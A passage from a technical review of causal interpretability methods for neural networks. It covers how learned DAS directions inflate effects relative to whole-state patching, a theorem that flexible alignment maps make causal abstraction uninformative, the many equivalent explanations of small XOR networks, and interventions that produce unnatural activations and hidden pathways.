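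In the two-neuron example, $\Delta$ is (2, 0) and $w$ is (0, 1). Swapping the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by +1. Swapping the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns the base activations into (0, −1) and changes the output by −1. Because the output is linear, the two effects add up exactly to the effect of the whole swap, which is 0.

For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that any one direction can have is

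$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^\top\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

In the example, this is ½(0 + 2) = 1, so no direction has a larger effect than the 45-degree one. When the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$ is below 90 degrees, the largest effect is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of the whole patch. This ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees.

Inflation is therefore possible even when the whole state has a large effect, as long as $w$ and $\Delta$ do not point the same way. Suppose $\Delta$ is (1, 0) and $w$ is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate transfers exactly the difference between the inputs and has an effect of 1. The direction with the largest effect gives 1.21, but only because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same on both inputs, so it isolates the variable less cleanly.

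### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the readout, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Only the final conversion to logits follows, so patching the whole state there reproduces the source run's output, and the effect equals the total effect, $T$. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, facts and IOI. After excluding cases with small test sets or no clear total effect, they had 1,168 combinations of task and model.

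For each one, they trained a single direction from the same random starting points under different objectives:

| Objective | What it rewards | Effect at the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A higher probability for the source's answer | Median of 1.64 to 3.00 $T$, depending on the model |
| Squared error | Matching each pair's total effect | Typically within 3% of $T$ |
| CDAS | Matching the source run's probabilities for every token | Median of 0.91 to 1.06 $T$, depending on the model |

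Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, produced an effect larger than $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. It keeps falling as the answer becomes more probable, even after the answer is more probable than in the source run. The other two objectives have a target, so overshooting it raises the loss.

The geometry also predicted, before any training, how large the effect could get. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the change in the state and the direction that affects the answer was 79.7 degrees, which allows an effect of about 3.3 $T$. The maximum predicted from the angle differed from the measured maximum by a median of 2% to 6%, depending on the model. In IOI with twenty names, each pair of names needs its own direction, so no single direction could reach $T$, but subspaces with at least 16 dimensions exceeded it in every model.

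IIA can hide these differences because it measures only whether the answer changes. In 317 of the 1,103 cases with an effect above $T$, the learned direction and whole-state patching both got every test pair right, even though the learned direction moved the logits further.

### Learned effects inside the network

In earlier layers, a single location carries only part of the total effect, so the whole-state effect has to be measured at each location. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in six models with up to a billion parameters, at every second layer and for each region of the sentence. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at those locations was 0.14 $T$.

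Whole-state patching at one location can miss a contribution that depends on another location. The researchers therefore patched each location together with one other region in the same layer and calculated how much the first location added. They used the larger of the single and joint results as a stricter reference. DAS still exceeded this reference at 15,998 locations. At 4,300 of them, DAS had a significant positive effect while whole-state patching did not, even by the stricter reference. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$.

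Much of the excess depends on attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, read a movie review containing "I cherished it", which the source run replaced with "I hated it". Patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 $T$, while patching only the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 $T$. When the researchers kept all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 $T$. The learned direction had been making later heads attend more to the verb. Across all locations, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

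The training target mattered here too. Squared error with the total effect as its target again produced an excess, with a median of 0.09 $T$, because the whole-state effect at most locations is much smaller than $T$. When the researchers used each location's own whole-state effect as the target instead, the result closely matched it. This is partly expected, since training toward a numerical target tends to bring the result close to it. The match shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the learned direction represents the right variable.

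### What changes in published results

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, tests methods for locating features on 29 grammatical tasks and ranks them by how far their interventions shift the log odds between two answers. DAS ranks first, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that its published scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching, which the benchmark includes as a baseline.

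They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the remaining methods beat it in only 76 of 600 cases. After they corrected the code, simple methods such as the difference between class averages came close to whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks, and DAS still exceeded it.

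Rebuilding the benchmark's maps in six models showed that the excess over whole-state patching at the locations DAS favoured accounted for the whole gap between the two methods. The higher score therefore does not show that DAS finds better locations. But the correction does not overturn everything in CausalGym, because the route it inferred through the sentence for words such as "any", which need an earlier negative word like "no", also appeared in the whole-state results.

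The score of a published sentiment direction is less clearly inflated. Tigges and colleagues reported 109.8% for it in Pythia-1.4B, at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. A repeat of the experiment gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% may be chance.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers take three steps whenever they report a learned effect:

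1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, alone and together with one other region, and keep the larger result.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned intervention with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and no training. The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B and are given as multiples of $T$. The last row comes from a second sentence, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

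| Location | DAS | Whole-state reference | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | At most 0.04 | 0.43 |

The check would have flagged the MLP direction in the IOI experiment, since patching the whole MLP had no positive effect. It would also flag the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated. Patching that direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole residual stream removed 123.6%, so a direction that the network really uses can have an inflated effect. The check can miss an illusory direction, such as the one in the toy network, where patching the direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. The check measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot replace tests of what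 a direction represents.

A reference near zero is not conclusive either, because the joint version adds only one other region and so would miss a contribution that appears only when three regions change together.

Whole-state patching is also the wrong reference when an experiment should change one variable and preserve others. Tanyel and Ayvaz used tasks in which the desired output was always the source's own answer, but in the earlier multiple-choice experiment it was an option from the base question. A whole vector can also carry the source's option label, which that experiment was not supposed to copy. This probably explains much of DAS's lead over whole-vector swaps there.

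## When too many explanations pass the test

DAS training can only choose which directions to swap, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map, meaning any invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates before the experimenter swaps some of those coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under five assumptions, this freedom makes any algorithm for a task an abstraction of any network that solves the task, which leaves the definition uninformative.

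### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns the input-restricted relation, which is the one that interchange interventions test. It covers joint and recursive swaps as well as single ones. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so we could list them as number 1, number 2 and so on. Text and digital images satisfy this, but vectors of arbitrary real numbers do not.
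2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights has this property with probability 1.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector makes that answer the network's clear first choice. A language model can violate this if its final vector is too small to rank every token in a large vocabulary first.
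4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in an order of layers that matches the algorithm, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption can fail in a network with ReLU neurons. It fails for the first pair's neurons in the hand-built network for four shapes. No map of those neurons, however flexible, could recover which shape a matching pair contained.

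### How the proof works

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes $p$ AND $q$, and we want to show that it follows an algorithm that stores $p$ as a variable $P$ and then returns $P$ AND $q$. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and build the map in three steps.

1. Relabel the states that inputs produce. The map sends the activations on input number $n$ to the coordinates $(n, n)$. This is possible because the four inputs have four different activation vectors. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can read $P$, or any other variable, from the first coordinate alone.
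2. Swap the first coordinate. With the base input (0, 1), which is number 2, and the source input (1, 0), which is number 3, the swap gives (3, 2). No input produces this pair. The algorithm takes $P = 1$ from the source and $q = 1$ from the base, so it returns "true".
3. Translate the pair back into activations. Nothing so far determines what (3, 2) should become, so we choose an unused activation vector from which the network answers "true". The third assumption guarantees that one exists. A small enough change to that vector doesn't alter the answer, so there are infinitely many to choose from.

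Each of the 12 mixed pairs, such as (3, 2), gets its own unused vector, which keeps the map invertible. The same construction works for an infinite list of inputs, because there are only countably many mixed combinations and uncountably many suitable vectors. In a deeper network, the proof repeats these steps layer by layer, and the leftover coordinate preserves the information about the input.

Now suppose the algorithm stores $q$ as $Q$ and returns $p$ AND $Q$. The same swap takes $Q = 0$ from the source and $p = 0$ from the base, so the answer should be "false". To get this answer, we send (3, 2) to a vector from which the network answers "false". Both algorithms then pass every test on the same network, because the map contains the answers that each algorithm requires.

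The proof assumes activations with unlimited precision. On a computer, a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so a single coordinate cannot identify every possible prompt. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists. Constructing the map takes complete knowledge of the network and its activations, and the paper compares this construction to extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent can find the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

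### Three kinds of map in practice

How flexible a map should be depends on how networks store information. Under the privileged bases hypothesis, individual neurons encode the variables. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each variable is encoded in a subspace, which can involve every neuron. Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, a variable can be encoded in any way, including along curved surfaces.

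*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests one kind of map for each hypothesis. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the experimenters search for the best ones to swap. The linear map is essentially the rotation that DAS learns. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, in which every layer can be undone exactly. Adding layers or widening them makes this map more flexible.

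The first experiments used a small network trained to over 99% accuracy on the hierarchical equality task. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the scores of the two algorithms based on equality relations fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, those scores were close to perfect in every layer. The earlier evidence about where the trained network stores the two relations therefore depends on using only linear maps.

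The researchers then applied the maps to a network with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer for the algorithm with both equality relations, where guessing would score about 50%. These scores come from held-out examples, although each is the best of several training runs. The theorem doesn't apply here, since the inputs are vectors of real numbers and an untrained network doesn't solve the task. The problem evidently extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

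One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the hidden activations encode this object, so the researchers blame the limited capacity of their reversible network. That is plausible, because after a swap the network has to respond as if it had compared the source's first object with the base's second. The trained network never makes that comparison, so the map would have to supply it. A low score can therefore mean that the map is too weak, even when a perfect one exists.

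### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. After A and B are introduced, the answer is B if A gives something away, and A if B does. The researchers intervened in the middle layer.

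Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but models of every size could be aligned with the algorithm almost perfectly when their weights were random. The two smallest models had lower scores after training than before, although the algorithm could still be aligned with them. The researchers suggest that late in training these models' activations come to point in similar directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information.

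They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every step, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. So training did have a detectable effect, in that it allowed simpler maps to succeed.

A perfect IIA from the eight-layer map therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned the task, because the map has been trained to produce the algorithm's answers and can perform much of the computation itself. An additional experiment supports this explanation. When the training and test sentences used different names, IIA on the test sentences was low, so the map had apparently learned how to handle particular names.

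### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The problem has sources other than flexible maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many explanations for networks so small that they could list the candidates. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it means that the data and the assumptions determine a single answer. Their main example is a network trained to compute exclusive-or (XOR), with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

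They tested two strategies. "Where-then-what" first finds a circuit and then interprets it, as the IOI study did. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for logic gates that matched its activations and could be computed from the gates assigned to the neurons feeding into it. This gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

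A single neuron can match more than one logic gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count every value above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. The next layer can rule out some of these interpretations, but in the XOR network hundreds remained per circuit.

"What-then-where" starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network, as DAS does. In this example, the researchers tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR within their depth limit. They searched groups of neurons for each formula's intermediate gates and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula.

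As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

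The 159 alignments are stronger evidence than the 45,543 circuit explanations because only the alignments were tested on predicting the result of swapping an internal value. The circuit search only checks that a circuit works alone and that its gates match the activations. However, Méloux and colleagues define IIA for each variable separately, and passing such tests doesn't guarantee passing joint ones, as the network with the fallback showed. Swapping several gates together might eliminate some of the 159.

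It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that this network is still far from a language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations can both be correct if they answer different questions or leave out different amounts of detail. The more detailed models of bubble sort, for example, don't contradict the less detailed ones.

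Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible when they explain the same behaviour, simplify the network in the same way and still differ in the algorithm or its location. XOR provides an example of different algorithms:

$$(A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND NOT } (A \text{ AND } B)$$

$$(A \text{ AND NOT } B) \text{ OR } (B \text{ AND NOT } A)$$

The first formula checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are. The second checks for each input whether it is the only true one. They always give the same answer, but neither is a simplified version of the other. A claim that the network uses the first formula and not the second needs evidence that distinguishes the two.

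It is less clear that two explanations conflict when they differ only in where they locate a variable. If one layer computes a variable and the next passes it on unchanged, swapping it in either layer can give a perfect score, and both locations are correct. The totals therefore probably overstate how many explanations conflict. Still, two different formulas with perfect alignments are enough to show that a perfect IIA doesn't identify a unique algorithm.

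*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. If we re-describe the network with an invertible function, the algorithm is still an abstraction of the result. A constructive abstraction assigns each variable a place, but only relative to the coordinates the researcher has chosen.

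### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the proof, which relies on maps that can send each mixed state anywhere. It also fits the Pythia results, where the scores of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy most closely. But the researchers say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

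The restriction to linear maps is a mistake if networks store important variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that do so when they repeat sequences of symbols, but as of August 2025 it reports no known example in a pretrained large language model. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map is enough for this variable because the circle lies in a plane, and swapping both of the plane's coordinates between inputs moves the whole variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* nevertheless counts the arrangement as non-linear. The lack of known exceptions only modestly supports the restriction, since researchers who search with linear maps are unlikely to find any.

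Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything. They then test an absurd algorithm in which the model writes "is" after a sentence about a man and "are" after one about a woman.

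Let $g$ be the extra neuron, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let $n$ be a direction that controls the verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so $n$ is −1 for each. Consider a map with the coordinates $g$ and $n - g$:

| State | $g$ | $n - g$ | $n$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −2 | −1 | is |
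| Base with $g$ from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |

The swap makes gender appear to control the verb. The map is linear and invertible, but it connects two directions that are unrelated in the model. In the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, one of the directions was dormant on real inputs, whereas here the model always uses $n$.

This case is easy to catch because the unpatched model outputs "is" after "the woman", which contradicts the algorithm. That check doesn't help when the algorithm and the model give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

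### Complexity, new inputs and random networks

An alternative is to allow flexible maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes some years earlier, since a powerful enough probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels. Pimentel and colleagues reported accuracy and complexity together, while Voita and Titov scored probes by how compactly they allow the labels to be described. None of these proposals settled the matter, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also finds no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

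Even without a set rate for trading accuracy against map complexity, the full curve of accuracy against map depth is more informative than a single score. In the largest Pythia model, training appears to have changed nothing if we look only at the eight-layer map, but comparing maps of different depths shows a clear change. Readers can't see this change if a paper reports only its most flexible map.

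Testing on new inputs is a stronger safeguard if the inputs are new in a relevant way. The maps for the random Pythia models passed an ordinary held-out test because the same names appeared in training, but they failed on different names. Even so, generalisation doesn't rule out every false explanation. If a map learned a general rule for detecting the order of the names, it would work on new names whether or not the model used that rule.

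A random-network control applies the same search to an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network scores just as high, the trained network's score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. The control would have shown this problem with the perfect scores on IOI. But subtracting the random network's score doesn't reliably measure what the trained network has learned, since the trained versions of the two smallest Pythia models scored below the random ones. The control also can't be used to determine which of several algorithms is right. The XOR networks were trained and performed their task, and they still had many perfect explanations.

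### What makes two interpretations the same

To count explanations, we need a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This rule needs some restriction on the maps that "implements" allows. With the theorem's unrestricted maps, every network that solved a task would implement every algorithm for it, so all those algorithms would count as equivalent.

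A practical test called Congruity compares two models without requiring an interpretation of either. It creates variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other model's. The score is 0 if a model's own variant is always closer and approaches 1 if neither is consistently closer.

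Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they had built to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four designs sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of models with the same design had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On IOI, the average was at least 0.73 within each of the two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

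The test measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one model's activations into the other's, so it also depends on an assumption about how models encode information. For IOI, the researchers had to know the circuits in advance. Because Congruity compares models, it cannot be used to choose between two formulas that both fit the same XOR network.

### Accepting several explanations

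Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If we want an explanation in order to predict or control a network, several may serve equally well. Preferring the simplest one would not always settle the choice, since it seems arbitrary to reject a different algorithm for using one more neuron.

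The dispute over interpretability illusions was also partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues defended DAS because its results allow prediction and control, while Makelov and colleagues wanted to know which mechanism the model uses. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) also argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Their paper appeared before the theorem, so it is not a reply to it.

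Accepting several explanations is reasonable only where their predictions agree. Two algorithms can pass the same tests and still predict different results for an untried intervention. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) therefore choose interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree, then discard the candidates that predict the wrong result. They stop when no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, all those that remain agree with it on every such intervention.

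They tested this on image classifiers trained on three-digit images in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time, exactly as often as the colour-based labels did. On average, 13.6 interventions per image were enough to certify what a network was responding to.

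The guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates, which is hard to ensure for a language model. In some tests, information in the network could bypass a unit that every candidate relied on, much as it can bypass a component through the residual stream. Certificates covering interventions on that unit could then be wrong without any warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the faulty certificates.

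## Activations that no input produces

The proof that flexible maps can fit any algorithm to a network relies on activation vectors that no input produces. Ordinary experiments create such vectors too. Inputs reach only a small part of activation space, and training shapes the network's behaviour only there. The network still computes an output from any other vector, but that output may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

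### Ordinary parts in an unusual combination

Suppose a location has three neurons, and the network has only three possible inputs, which produce the activations (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). A unit in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2+h_3-5)$. The activations add up to 2 for each input, so this unit is inactive on all three. Now we run the network on the first input and copy in activations of individual neurons from the other two.

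| Copied into (2, 0, 0) | Activations | Sum | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Second neuron, from the second input | (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Third neuron, from the third input | (2, 0, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Both, each from its own input | (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 1 |

Every neuron still holds a value that some input gives it. Neither swap alone activates the unit, but the two together do, so testing one swap at a time would never reveal the effect. Copying both neurons from the same input would leave the unit off, so the extra risk here comes from using several sources.

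Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that the problem is nearly unavoidable. In their simplest case, the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost point gives a state $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. In a $d$-dimensional ball, taking each coordinate from a different source can give a state $r\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, or about $28r$ for a vector with 768 entries.

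They prove in general that some coordinate swap leaves the set of natural activations unless the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. To see why, suppose no swap leaves the set, and pick any such combination. For each coordinate, some natural vector has the right value, so we can start from any natural vector and build the combination by copying in one coordinate at a time. Each swap stays in the set, so the finished vector belongs to it. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every combination. The same argument applies to the blocks of directions that DAS swaps, since they are coordinates after a rotation.

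The theorem guarantees only that some swaps produce activations outside the set. If activations are spread evenly over the disc, about one random swap in ten does so.

In the toy network that Wu and colleagues discuss in their reply, an input $x$ produces $(x, 0, x)$. Copying the third neuron from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces. This contradicts their claim that interchange interventions stay "by construction" within the activations that inputs can produce. The claim does hold for swapping the whole vector at one location, although later layers may still combine that vector with others from the base run.

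### How far common methods stray

Grant and colleagues compared natural and patched activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the vectors in one set must move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between natural activations and the natural vectors that each intervention was supposed to imitate. They tested three methods:

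- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two class averages to an activation. They applied it at four token positions in 100 contexts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- **Sparse autoencoders** replace an activation with its reconstruction. They used 2,000 vectors from layer 25 of the same model.
- **Boundless DAS** swaps a learned subspace. They used 1,000 vectors from the earlier experiment on Alpaca.

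All three exceeded the baseline. The distance shows that patched activations differ from natural ones, but not whether the network responds to the difference, and Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid. Some experiments deliberately move activations much further from natural ones, including one they cite that multiplied features by up to 15. Larger changes also allow more interaction, as the curvature bound showed.

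### Divergence that makes no difference

A change to an activation is harmless to the output if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. When a weight matrix $W$ multiplies an activation $h$, adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to $h$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything the network computes after a given layer. They define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes that leave the output the same when added to any activation in a chosen set.

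They also describe a variable that affects later layers only through its sign. Suppose $b$ is such a variable, and the natural values of $(a, b)$ are (1, 2) and (5, 10). Copying $b$ from the first state into the second gives (5, 2), a new combination with the same output. Grant and colleagues present this as a case of the null-space, but it doesn't quite meet their definition, because the same change isn't harmless in every state. The swap lowers $b$ by 8, and lowering $b$ by 8 in the first state would turn 2 into −6 and flip its sign.

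Whether divergence matters also depends on the claim. Adding $v$ does not change the product $Wh$, but it can change what individual neurons contribute to it, so it could mislead a researcher studying those neurons.

### Divergence that opens a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues call a unit, direction or subcircuit a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after an intervention. The subspace illusion, in which a patch moves activations along a dormant direction, is one example. They construct another with three units that read four activations:

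$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is $u_1+u_2+u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this difference to the states of class B.

| State | Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
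|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch turns both B states into A. The first changes class only through $u_3$, which no natural state activates, but the second changes class through $u_1$, which the first A state also uses. Grant and colleagues' claim that the patch works only by activating a hidden circuit is therefore too broad.

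They also move the patched states to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. The score is then no longer positive, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. The last row of the table weakens that argument, because both patched states move to the average of class A, which the network does not classify as class A. That average is also a state that no input produces, so the loss of the effect is not enough to determine what caused it.

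A hidden pathway can also lie dormant until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the scores for three classes are

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

where $c$ comes from the context and A wins ties with B. For the first patched state, $y_A$ is 0.25 and $y_C$ is $c - 0.5$, so the answer is A until $c$ exceeds 0.75 and C after that. No natural state gives C unless $c$ exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with small values of $c$ would see nothing wrong.

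Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and repeating interventions in different contexts, though nobody can test every context. They also suggest checking which ReLU units a patch switches on, a check that would have revealed $u_3$ immediately.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The same small network shows why zero ablation is safe only if inputs produce zeros for the ablated activation. The third activation, $h_3$, is 1 in all four natural states. Zero ablation of $h_3$ turns the first A state into (1, 0, 0, 0) and activates $u_3$. Mean and resample ablation leave $h_3$ at 1, so they change nothing.

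Mean ablation keeps each activation near the centre of its range, but the resulting vector may be one that no input produces. Replacing the whole vector with the average for class A gives the state with a score of 0, even though both natural A states have positive scores. A researcher could mistake this drop in score for a loss of information about the class.

Resample ablation of the whole vector does best by this standard because it always produces a natural state at that location. Resampling only part of the vector loses this advantage. For example, copying $h_1$ from the first A state into the second gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which activates $u_3$ even though both states belong to class A.

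### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a second objective to DAS, called the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. Suppose that after a swap one variable should have the value $u$ and another the value $w$. They average natural activations from inputs on which the algorithm gives those two values, and call the result $h_{CL}$. The loss rewards a patched vector $\hat h$ for being close to this average and pointing the same way:

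$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

In the Alpaca experiment, small weights on this loss reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. The original dataset contained few suitable natural activations, so the researchers had to generate inputs that produced them.

They then tested a version that applies only to the directions DAS has assigned to variables, and trained with it alone. The data were artificial vectors from ten classes, with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise.

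| Training objective | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| CL loss | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The CL loss gave higher IIA when training used closely spaced classes and testing used widely spaced ones, and also in the reverse case. Across 30 training runs, differences in the distance accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes. An increase of 0.01 in the distance predicted a modest drop in IIA of about a third of a percentage point. The runs used three different training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the correlation.

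Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Another weakness is that the target is an average. In their example, the network does not assign the average of class A to class A. The average also can't be computed if no input gives two variables the required values together, which is likely when an experiment combines several sources.

### Matching whole distributions

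Another approach, *CDAS*, trains a DAS swap to match the source run's next-token probability distribution instead of a single target. Bao and colleagues introduced it in 2026 and argue that objectives which only maximise the probability of an answer are prone to overfitting. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the CDAS loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

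However, CDAS constrains the outputs, not the activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 locations where whole-state patching had no clear positive effect. Directions trained with the CDAS loss still had a significant positive effect at 80% of these locations, compared with 93% for ordinary DAS. The loss is lowest when patching reproduces the source's full output distribution, even at a location that normally contributes nothing, so training may find another way to produce that distribution.

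Limiting the size of a change doesn't solve this either. When Muratore and Mathis's method edits an activation without a source, they cap the edit based on the size of the changes that swaps produce at the same location. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping along one direction can activate pathways that swapping the whole vector leaves inactive, even though it never moves the activation further.

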